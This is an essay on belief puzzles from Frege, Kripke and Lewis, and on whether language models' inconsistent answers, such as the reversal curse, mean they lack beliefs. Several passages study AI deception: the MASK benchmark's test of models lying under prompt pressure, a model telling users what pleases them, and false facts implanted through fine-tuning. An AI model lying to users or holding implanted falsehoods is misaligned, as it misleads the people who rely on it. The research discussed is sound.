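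Two principles connect what people accept with what they believe. Disquotation is the principle that if a competent speaker sincerely accepts a sentence after reflection, she believes the proposition it expresses. Converse disquotation is the principle that if she rejects the sentence or withholds acceptance, she doesn't believe that proposition. Lois accepts "Superman is strong", so by disquotation she believes that he is. She rejects "Clark Kent is strong", so by converse disquotation she doesn't believe that he is. If the two sentences express the same proposition, she both believes it and doesn't believe it, which is impossible. Because she also accepts "Clark Kent is not strong", she would believe both the proposition and its negation, although there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

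The philosopher Benson Mates showed in 1950 that synonyms cause similar trouble. Suppose Ruth knows that a fortnight is fourteen days but has met people who think it is ten. She is sure that everyone who believes the holiday lasts a fortnight believes it lasts a fortnight, but she doubts that everyone who believes the holiday lasts a fortnight believes it lasts fourteen days. The two claims differ only by a synonym, and Ruth understands both expressions, so the problem comes from sameness of meaning and not from a missing fact about the world. Church answered that her doubt is really about the word "fortnight" and not about anyone's beliefs about the holiday.

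**Two languages.** Kripke's Pierre accepts "Londres est jolie" and rejects "London is pretty". Salmon's *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* sets out the assumptions behind the puzzle. Because Pierre accepts the French sentence, disquotation in French makes it true to say, in French, that he believes that London is pretty. Accurate translation preserves truth, so the same report is true in English. Because he rejects the English sentence, disquotation in English implies that he also believes that London is not pretty. The argument never replaces one name with another within a language, so rejecting that kind of replacement doesn't remove the problem. According to Kripke, Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

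Kripke's other example uses only one name. Peter has heard of a pianist named Paderewski and a politician named Paderewski, and does not realise that they are the same man. He may accept "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and reject it when thinking of the politician. The sentence is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in how he thinks of the man.

"Leeds is north of London" and "London is south of Leeds" seem to state one fact. Whether they express one proposition or two depends partly on whether "north of" and "south of" stand for different relations, and the same question arises for "parent of" and "child of". In *Converse Relations* (1985), Timothy Williamson argued that each pair stands for a single relation. If there were two, he reasoned, nothing in the way we use "north of" could settle whether it stands for one of them or for the other with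 the names taken in the opposite order. In *Neutral Relations* (2000), Kit Fine argued that a single fact should not come from two different relations, and that the relation underlying both sentences has no direction.

If Williamson and Fine are right, someone who believed that Leeds is north of London but not that London is south of Leeds would both accept and fail to accept the same fact. A defender of Frege could still say that the sentences express two thoughts about that fact. But Lois and Pierre cannot tell by comparing their two sentences that both state the same fact, whereas any competent speaker who compares "Leeds is north of London" with "London is south of Leeds" will see it immediately. If such a speaker can produce one and not the other, mistaken identity is unlikely to be the reason.

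### Two thoughts or one proposition

Frege's solution is that Lois has two different thoughts. A name has a reference, which is the thing it stands for, and a sense, which is a way of presenting that thing. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same reference but different senses, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express different thoughts. Frege added that in a report of someone's belief, a name refers to its usual sense instead of its usual reference. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" are therefore about different things, and one can be true while the other is false.

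The main objection is that people may not all attach the same sense to a name. Suppose many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics. His mother and his students think of him differently, and a reporter who says "many people believe it" may not know how any of them think of him. If the report required them all to have the same thought, it would usually be false. Frege's defenders can reply that the believers only need to think of Smith in ways similar enough to the one the reporter associates with his name. They then have to say how similar is enough. If they allow any way of thinking of Smith, the theory can no longer separate Lois's two beliefs, but if they require an exact match, the original objection returns.

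Salmon's solution keeps a single proposition and adds a third element, the guise. Belief in a proposition $p$ then amounts to inward assent to it under at least one guise. Salmón writes this assent as BEL, a relation between a believer, a proposition and a guise:

$$A \text{ believes } p \iff \exists g\,[A \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \,\land\, \text{BEL}(A, p, g)]$$

The symbol $\exists g$ means "there is a guise $g$ such that". Because the formula contains three elements, "not" can go in several places, and each gives a different description of Lois. Let $p$ be the proposition that Superman is strong, which on this theory is also the proposition that Clark Kent is strong:

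| Description | What it requires | Does it fit Lois? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes $p$ | Some guise under which she grasps $p$ and assents | Yes, the "Superman" guise |
| Withholds belief from $p$ | Some guise under which she grasps $p$ and does not assent | Yes, the "Clark Kent" guise |
| Disbelieves $p$ | Some guise under which she grasps not-$p$ and assents | Yes, she accepts "Clark Kent is not strong" |
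| Does not believe $p$ | No guise under which she grasps $p$ and assents | No |

It is contradictory to say that someone believes $p$ and doesn't believe $p$, but not that they believe $p$ and withhold belief from it. Converse disquotation obscured this difference because, under that principle, any rejection proves that a person doesn't believe. Salmon therefore keeps disquotation, which he thinks is true because of what "believe" means, and says that Pierre's case refutes the converse. According to Salmon, Kripke instead favoured the answer that it is neither true nor false that Pierre believes that London is pretty. A defender of guises can also explain that Lois is rational because she believes a proposition and its negation under different guises. Believing both under the same guise would be irrational.

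The theory surprisingly implies that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true. Its defenders usually say that the sentence is misleading. If John never drinks, "John is sober today" is true, but it wrongly suggests that he is sometimes drunk. In the same way, the sentence about Lois suggests that she would agree if someone asked her whether Clark Kent is strong.

Stephen Schiffer objects that, if the theory is right, most readers of the comics believe a proposition and its negation. They believe that Lois believes that Superman is strong, and also that she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. Unlike Lois, they know that Superman is Clark Kent, so they don't have the excuse of mistaking one man for two. *Illogical Belief* (Salmon 1989) traces the objection to unstated principles about belief and deductive reasoning. A defender can also reply that a guise can be a way of thinking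 of a whole proposition, not only of a person. Readers who know that there is one man may still think the two sentences about Lois's beliefs mean different things, and so grasp one proposition about her under two guises.

### The same belief, reported differently

The theories of Frege and Salmon may be more similar than they look. *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) describes Fred, who reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but is not greatly affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, an eccentric neighbour of whom he was very fond, has died, and Fred is upset. Mark Twain was Clemens's pen name. If a belief consisted only of a person's attitude to the man and his death, Fred would already have had it after reading the newspaper, so a change in belief could not explain his change in mood.

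Heck concludes that Fred acquires a new belief when he talks to the grocer, but argues that this doesn't yet show that the belief has a different content. Heck also asks why a guise that forms part of belief shouldn't count as part of the content. Anyone who counts it is close to Frege's view. Both sides therefore need something besides the man and what is true of him to explain what people do, and they disagree partly about what to call "content".

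The need also arises in everyday cases, not just unusual ones like secret identities. Heck once watched a cat through a study window for a minute or two before realising it was Heck's indoor cat Joe, who had got out. Recognising anything takes a step like this, from "that creature" to "Joe", so a theory that treated such cases as rare exceptions would leave much of ordinary thinking unexplained.

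In 1989, Mark Crimmins and John Perry accepted Salmon's picture of belief but gave a different account of sentences that report beliefs. Someone who says "It is raining" is talking about rain in a particular place, though the sentence doesn't mention the place. In their view, a belief report similarly concerns the believer's notion of a thing, or way of thinking about it, without mentioning that notion. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is normally about her Clark Kent notion, and is false because she doesn't hold the belief through that notion.

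| Theory | What Lois believes | "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | One of two thoughts about the same man | False |
| Salmon | One proposition, under only one of two guises | True but misleading |
| Crimmins and Perry | One proposition, by way of only one of two notions | Normally false |

Critics object that everything a sentence says should come from some part of the sentence. Without this limit, someone in a suitable conversation might use "2 + 2 = 4" to tell a friend that she is going to the shops, and we would have no reason to deny that the sentence itself says so. Defenders of unmentioned elements reply that examples like the rain are too common to dismiss. The philosopher Mark Richard avoided the objection by holding that the word "believes" itself expresses different relations in different conversations. This debate concerns the meaning of "believes"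 more than Lois's state of mind, since Salmon could accept everything that Crimmins and Perry say about what goes on in her mind.

### Fragmented belief

Other philosophers explain inconsistent beliefs by dividing up a person's information. David Lewis used himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so in the standard model his set $B$ would be empty. An empty set is contained in every other set, so Lewis would have believed every proposition, which he did not. He suggested that his beliefs had been divided into separate fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations.

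Robert Stalnaker developed the idea of fragmented belief in *Inquiry* (1984). A fragmented person has several sets of open worlds, or fragments, $B_1, B_2, \dots$, each consistent. If $B_1 \subseteq p$ but $B_2 \not\subseteq p$, she acts on $p$ when the first fragment guides her but not when the second does. She may also have $p$ in one fragment and "if $p$ then $q$" in another, and never conclude that $q$. Each of her actions can be rational given the fragment that guides it, even if no single picture of the world guides them all.

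*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) illustrates the idea with a telephone directory. In the early 1980s, computer hackers valued "reverse phone books", which listed entries by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up its owner's name, then call and use the name to gain the owner's trust. An ordinary directory contained the same entries, but finding a number's owner in it could mean reading hundreds of pages.

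Memory can work like an ordinary directory. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, insists that he knows and can't come up with the name. Elga and Rayo describe him with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, which is a situation that calls on a piece of information, with what he can immediately use in that situation:

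| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| Someone gives a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A plain list of Jack's beliefs would get one of the rows wrong. If the list includes the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we would expect him to answer both questions, and if it doesn't, we would expect him to answer neither.

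Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks thin, bearded men from police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, clean-shaven one. Another witness does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, and we could say that each believes both that he did and that he didn't, but they would behave differently when given the same task. Calling them confused doesn't capture this difference, but a table can record which description guides each witness in which task.

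### The word ending in "mt"

Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". One answer is "dreamt". Most people who fail to think of it know the word and how to spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have thought they already knew that. On this account, solving the puzzle makes information they already had available for a new purpose, without giving them any new information.

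The access table for this example comes from Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, where someone is trying to complete a crossword entry with four blanks followed by M and T. Each row now contains a probability function, which records how likely she takes various things to be. Let $D$ be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word with the spelling D-R-E-A-M-T:

| Elicitation condition | Probability of $D$ |
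|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Elga and Rayo treat belief as a feature of the whole table, so $D$ can have a low probability in the second row even though she has no doubt that "dreamt" is a word. If a high probability in one row were enough for belief, she would also believe that $D$ is false, because that has a high probability in the second row. If belief required a high probability in every row, she would not believe $D$. On their view, someone believes something if her table predicts enough of the behaviour we would expect from a person with that belief.

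Elga and Rayo also explain why it would not help to give the solver a single, slightly illogical state of mind. Suppose that we require her to respect only obvious entailments, in the sense that if $A_1$ obviously entails $A_2$, she must not consider $A_1$ more probable than $A_2$. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so for a single function $q$ that assigns probabilities to sentences,

$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$$

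She would have to respect the entailment from the first line of the proof to the last, however hard it was to discover. An access table removes this requirement, because she has to respect a step only in situations where she has the relevant sentences in mind, and no single situation has to include all the steps.

The most serious objection is that a table could be made to fit any behaviour. If Jack gets one question right and another wrong, we can always add a row, and with enough rows the table would only list what he does without explaining it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this problem, and want rows fine enough to capture most of a person's dispositions but coarse enough to show a pattern. "Someone gives an apartment and asks for the name" is a useful condition because it would cover many apartments and neighbours, unlike a row for each question Jack has failed. Elga and Rayo give no exact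 rule for finding this balance. Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than adding impossible worlds to the standard model, but still considers it a crude simplification.

### Mistaken identity and failed recall

Guises and fragments can both explain why a person answers one question correctly and another wrongly. A person with a guise-bound belief believes a proposition under one guise but not under another because she does not recognise that both present the same proposition. If her belief is fragmented, she uses the information in some circumstances but not in others, even if she would recognise the two forms as equivalent.

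Lois has a guise-bound belief. Even if she sees "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" side by side, she will accept the first and reject the second until she learns that Clark Kent is Superman. Jack's problem is that the apartment number 23-H does not bring Beatrice Ogden's name to mind. If someone asks him whether the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he will say yes. He has not mistaken her for two people or 23-H for two apartments, and he needs no new fact about either.

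Converse relations can cause both problems. Someone learning English who has mixed up "lend" and "borrow" might accept that Ann lent Ben a bicycle and deny that Ben borrowed one from Ann. Comparing the sentences would not help, although this person probably doesn't understand both well enough for us to infer a belief from each answer. A fluent speaker may immediately name Mr Patel as his sister's dentist but be unable to answer when asked which of his relatives is a patient of Mr Patel. He would agree at once that the two facts are equivalent.

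Elga and Rayo do not think the formal difference between the approaches is significant. They say a proposition paired with a guise, or way of presenting it, can play the same role as a row of an access table if we treat the guise as a condition under which the person can use the proposition. But then a guise would no longer have to be a way in which something appears to the thinker. "Being asked for a name" would count as a guise, and the theory could no longer explain why Lois keeps denying that Clark Kent is strong while Jack concedes at the first hint.

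An access table also doesn't specify how the person's mind stores or produces information. Two rows may draw on the same store, and a fact in a row may be worked out only when it is needed. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with a bookseller from the logician Rohit Parikh. A customer who wants a book quickly need not care whether it comes from a warehouse or from a machine that prints it on demand. Jack's table would be the same whether he had a single memory that he could reach only from the name or a one-way link from the name to the apartment.

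A hint can help in both kinds of case, so a tester who wants to distinguish them should be careful about what the hint reveals. Telling Lois that Clark Kent is Superman gives her the fact she lacks. It is better to ask first whether one sentence could be true and the other false. Lois will say yes, but if someone asks Jack whether Beatrice Ogden could live in 23-H without being the person in 23-H, he will say that the question makes no sense.

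## Can a model with inconsistent answers have beliefs at all?

Guises and fragments explain how a believer such as Lois or Jack can answer one question correctly and an equivalent one wrongly. But these explanations presuppose beliefs, and many philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models have any, partly because the models give inconsistent answers. How much this inconsistency matters depends on what a belief is.

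### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by whether their predictions are accurate enough, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to be on the ground" is a poor explanation, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple will want this. A good one is "She bought a coffee because she wanted one", which predicts that she won't want another after drinking several and is far easier to use than predicting her behaviour from atomic physics.

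Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle derive these answers from the model's weights, but it is much easier to predict them by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. The same approach can work even when the model makes something up. If it writes without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

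Lederman and Mahowald allow for some inconsistency. People make speech errors and remember things that never happened. Their beliefs don't explain these mistakes, but they explain enough of their other behavior for people to count as having beliefs. If a model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, we could no longer predict anything by supposing that it had beliefs about Lu. If it did so on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

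The reversal curse falls between these cases because it is widespread but follows a pattern. If GPT-4 believed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother, we would expect it to name her son, and it didn't. An interpretationist could deny that GPT-4 had the belief, or attribute the belief and add that the model often can't use a fact when the question starts from the item that usually comes second in the training text. This addition covers many facts, so the explanation stays easy to use, but it relies on word order in the training text, which has no role in ordinary explanations by belief.

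An explanation also gains support when it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to construct it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of options described by graded attributes. A behavioural model fitted to some of a language model's choices predicted its other choices well. Interpretationists need this kind of regularity, although these choices may be better evidence of what a model favours than of what it takes to be true.

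The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also focuses on what a believer is disposed to do, but he does not expect a yes-or-no verdict in every case. On his account, someone believes a proposition if she has enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it, such as asserting it if asked, acting on it, drawing conclusions from it and being surprised to find it false. He argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that a person with only some of these dispositions may neither clearly believe the proposition nor clearly fail to. For example, someone slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname may be able to pick it from a list long after she can no longer recall it unprompted, and there may be no particular day on which she stopped believing it was his name.

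A model that recognises the right answer to a reverse question but can't produce it resembles the forgetful roommate. Schwitzgebel's account can handle any amount of inconsistency by describing what the model will and won't do. Saying "the model believes it" becomes less informative as the exceptions multiply, and at some point it is false. His account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. A model without experiences would lack those dispositions even if its answers were perfectly consistent.

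### Stable representations and unstable behaviour

Other theories also require the right internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find good evidence of representations in models such as Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate classifier could identify whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. Changing the activity that represented a square changed the moves the model predicted, which shows that the model used this information.

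Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and Goldstein and Levinstein call such instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that models have beliefs and desires. It makes a model's outputs hard to explain as different means to one goal. It is also a problem for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal state with a certain causal role, because a state that guides the model's answers under one prompt but not another may not have that role.

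Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a new agent. A model that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday would be two agents with different goals, and each could be stable. But researchers usually test consistency by asking each question in a separate conversation. If each conversation has its own agent, every inconsistency in these tests is a disagreement between two agents, and the tests could never count against belief. The reply also doesn't explain why two agents with the same weights would disagree about who Tom Cruise's mother is.

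The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This could explain why a model's position on the war in Ukraine varies with the language of the question. It explains most reversal failures poorly, because a model with that goal would name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when asked, if it could.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person's mental state is a belief only if she can revise it in response to strong evidence. This is a problem for the view that models have beliefs, because a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed whatever a user says. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's activations do change during a conversation. They compare activations to occurrent beliefs, which a person has in mind at the moment, and weights to dispositional beliefs, which she has even when thinking of something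 else. The distinction is also useful for understanding the reversal curse. Models can usually reverse a fact given in their context but not one they learned in a single direction, so the case for coherent belief is stronger for what a model is currently processing than for what it has stored.

Newer systems also provide better evidence of stable behaviour. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs, can break a task into parts, test their work and change the plan when something fails. A natural explanation for this behaviour is what the agent believes about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an agent's goals come from its user, that each session usually starts without memories of the last, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. An agent may therefore keep a consistent picture of a program for hours and still answer a factual question differently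 when a user rewords it.

### Libraries and role-play

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries or printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a version of this view on which models pass on information that people have written down but have no beliefs. This view easily explains inconsistency, since the books in a library may disagree, and some, like a telephone directory, are easy to search in only one direction. But a library whose books all agreed still wouldn't have beliefs, so someone who holds this view needs more than inconsistency to show that models lack them.

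*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Its example is the game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time.

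Consistent answers within one conversation therefore don't show that a model had settled on something in advance. On the role-play view, two wordings of a question might also bring out two characters with different opinions, so the view is compatible with much inconsistency. But the game is a special case because nothing in training determines which object the model should choose. Training does favour "Paris" as the capital of France, and a model may give that answer in almost any role that calls for the truth.

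### When inconsistency is a fault

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a model should be consistent from whether it is. They use the contrast between a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because standards of rationality apply to people, and a toaster, which isn't irrational because those standards don't apply to it.

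Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is supposed to be true, so it is a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, though not to imagine it. The states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, and a false representation that did this well would not be defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world. Fine-tuning a model to be truthful can give its states the further purpose of being true, in which case they may be beliefs and ought to be consistent. However, Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the raters think is true rather than what is true.

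On this view, inconsistency is not in itself evidence that a model lacks beliefs. It may be evidence that the model has beliefs and is irrational. To extend the idea to degrees of confidence, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the probabilities of answers that agree and disagree:

$$\text{confidence in } p = \frac{P(\text{agree})}{P(\text{agree}) + P(\text{disagree})}$$

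If a model gives "yes" and similar answers a total probability of 60%, "no" and similar answers 20%, and evasive answers the other 20%, its confidence in $p$ is 0.75. Its confidence that $p$ is false should then be 0.25, but a separate question about not-$p$ could produce a different figure.

Hofweber and colleagues use a known mathematical result to explain why this would be a fault in a model that aims at truth. The result measures error by how far each confidence is from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. It then adds the squares of these distances. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in $p$ and 0.6 in not-$p$. Lowering both by 0.15 reduces the error whether or not $p$ is true:

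| Confidence in $p$ and in not-$p$ | Error if $p$ is true | Error if $p$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

A model whose confidences break the rules of probability is always less accurate than it could have been. But if two wordings of $p$ produce different figures, the proposed measure of confidence doesn't determine which one is the model's confidence in $p$. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that the measure won't work for a model that lies.

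It can be hard to tell whether an inconsistent model is being irrational. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but models learn from text that contains many, so a model that contradicts itself may be reproducing its training data accurately. To distinguish this from a failure to be coherent, Hofweber and several of the same colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to reflect how incoherent the text was.

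Contradictory text can't explain the reversal failures with invented celebrities, because the training sentences about them didn't conflict. Not every reversal failure is a contradiction, either. A model that names Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", but answers "I don't know" when asked what he composed, has failed to use a fact without denying it. A wrong answer to the second question, such as the name of someone else's work, would contradict the first answer only if it ruled out Hawthorne having composed "Abyssal Melodies".

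### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs in a model's internal activity instead of in its answers. They ask whether the model marks sentences as true or false internally and uses these marks to decide what to write. They propose four conditions for counting such a representation as a belief:

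| Condition | What it requires | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as false |
| Coherence | It respects logic, gives reworded sentences the same verdict and covers combinations of sentences | It marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
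| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects | It works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

Herrmann and Levinstein require all four criteria because something other than a belief can meet any one of them. In earlier work, they re-examined classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had apparently learned to detect something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Coherence isn't enough either, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

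All four conditions come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein expect no model to be perfectly coherent, and point out that people aren't either. The more coherent a representation is, other things being equal, the more useful it is to call it a belief. If nothing in a model came close to meeting the conditions, they think attributing beliefs to it would probably not be very helpful.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested the conditions by training linear probes on models' internal activity, including that of single attention heads. In large models, this activity distinguished true from false sentences well. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behavior, as the use condition requires. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were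 particularly encouraging for single attention heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results fit some standard accounts of belief.

A "moderate" score is hard to interpret without a minimum standard or a comparable score for people. Since the conditions are graded, a moderate score doesn't rule out belief, but it weakens the case for belief where reworded and reversed questions matter most. The success on uniformity also depends partly on the choice of training data. Herrmann and Levinstein had cited evidence that the direction representing truth can differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

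A model could meet the coherence condition and still have the reversal curse. These methods check whether the model registers a complete sentence as true. A model might register "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as true, because the sentence contains his name, and still be unable to name him when asked who her son is. A model with a coherent internal record could also give inconsistent answers if that record were only one of several influences on what it wrote.

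### Do the answers hold together?

If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, it should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, and it should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked how to get from the south of France to the capital. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses this idea in a test of lying. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so the test must first establish what the model believes.

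Ren and colleagues ask each model about a fact three times without pressuring it to lie. For facts with a yes-or-no answer, they add two questions about related details. They count the model as having a belief if the answers agree and record "no belief" otherwise. They then check whether the model contradicts the belief when a prompt gives it a reason to, for example by asking it to write misleading publicity. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and Ren and colleagues take this as support for studying beliefs in language models.

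If each of the five answers were equally likely to imply yes or no, all five would agree only about 6% of the time. But three of the questions are repeats, so they mostly measure randomness, and facts with a numerical answer get no related questions. Larger models also know more facts, which may explain their improved consistency, as it can with paraphrases. Across 27 models, the correlation between training compute and accuracy was 0.87.

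MASK also defines conflicting answers as a lack of belief, so it can't be used to find out whether they can come from real beliefs. A person with fragmented beliefs might give conflicting answers and still believe something, but MASK would label her "no belief". This is a sensible precaution in a test of lying, because it would be unfair to treat confusion as dishonesty.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can make its answer seem much firmer than it is. A January 2026 study of "neighbourhood consistency", which is agreement among answers to related questions, selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When the researchers added interfering material to the context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The 30 identical answers had shown only that the model was reliable with that prompt. The drop doesn't show that the model had no belief to begin with, since it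 may have deferred to the new material, as people sometimes give way when others contradict them. But giving up two thirds of its answers so easily suggests that the model didn't hold them very firmly.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models to test how firmly models hold facts. They checked whether a model used an implanted fact in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether the model kept asserting it when challenged. They also used probes to compare the model's internal activity for implanted facts and for facts it had learned normally.

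Prompting and direct edits to the weights did not implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many artificial documents that treated a fact as true often did, and the implanted facts then behaved much like ordinary knowledge. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were the exception, as they were easily dislodged and looked different internally. A single model can therefore hold one proposition firmly and another only superficially, and an overall verdict on whether it "has beliefs" would hide the difference.

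### The comparison with people

People are inconsistent too. Most find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but we still say they have beliefs about which letter comes before which.

People's answers also shift with wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment doesn't show how many individuals would have contradicted themselves. It also measured choices, which depend on what people want as well as what they believe. Even so, a theory of belief that required answers never to change with wording would exclude most people.

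The comparison with backward recall is weaker than it looks. Someone who can't immediately say which letter comes before "q" can recite the alphabet from an earlier point until she reaches it. A model that reasons before answering may do something similar, but the models fine-tuned on sentences about invented celebrities showed no sign of even a weak link in the reverse direction. The alphabet is also a special case, since people learn it as a sequence to recite. A closer comparison would be to teach people the same sentences about Daphne Barrington and test their recall in both directions.

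People and models also differ in what happens after a mistake. If someone reminds Jack that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he may remember it the next time he hears the apartment number. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but without memory or further training, it will make the same mistake in the next one. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires stability over time, and note that philosophers disagree about this even for people.

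We also learn much of what people believe from their actions, not just from their answers to questions. Someone who struggles to recall a neighbour's name can still take a misdelivered parcel to the right door. For a model that only writes text, most of the behavioural evidence comes from the same kind of output whose consistency is in doubt. Agents that carry out long tasks provide evidence more like the parcel delivery, because a false belief about a file or a program can make the task fail. So far, researchers have tested reversed and reworded facts mainly by asking questions.

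## Are a model's beliefs tied to particular guises?

This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models have beliefs. Interpretationists can accept this if it explains a model's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald give another reason to accept it, which is that models can make up names for new things. When a model writes "Shakespeare", the word may refer to the poet only because the people who wrote the training text used it that way, just as a photocopy of his name still refers to him. But no earlier text settles what a new name refers to. Its reference would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to something.

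If models have beliefs, perhaps GPT-4 believed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer was Tom Cruise's mother under one guise and not under another. A search of research preprints in October 2026 found no work that tests this idea, but it was too brief to show that none exists. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses Frege's notion of sense, but as part of a theory of what names mean. The closest match was Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies a related idea, the mental file, to AI systems. The test used here therefore comes from the philosophers' cases, not from a study of language models.

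### One file or two

A mental file is a collection of information that a thinker treats as being about one thing. Cappelen and Dever use the idea to explain how a credit-scoring network's "high risk" output could be about a particular applicant, Lucie, rather than about anyone who fits its data. They suggest that the data are about Lucie if she is their main causal source, even if some of the data are false. They are discussing reference rather than belief, and they warn that talk of files is a metaphor.

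The file metaphor still helps show how the two cases differ. Lois has two files for one man, and "strong" is in only one of them. Tom Cruise and his mother are two people, so they should have separate files. In this picture, GPT-4 has the mother's name in the son's file but lacks the son's name in the mother's. Correcting this would mean copying an entry from one file to the other, whereas Lois needs to discover that both her files are about the same man.

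### What would count as a guise-bound belief

Lois meets four conditions, and each suggests something to check in a model:

| Condition | Lois | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Competence with both forms | She understands both sentences | It can answer other questions in each form |
| A standing attitude under one form | She goes on thinking that Superman is strong | It keeps giving the answer and uses it in other tasks |
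| No recognition of the link | She thinks Superman could be strong and Clark Kent weak | It treats the two forms as claims that could differ in truth |
| Change on learning the link | Once she learns that Clark Kent is Superman, she concludes that he is strong | Once someone tells it only that the forms are equivalent, it gives the missing answer |

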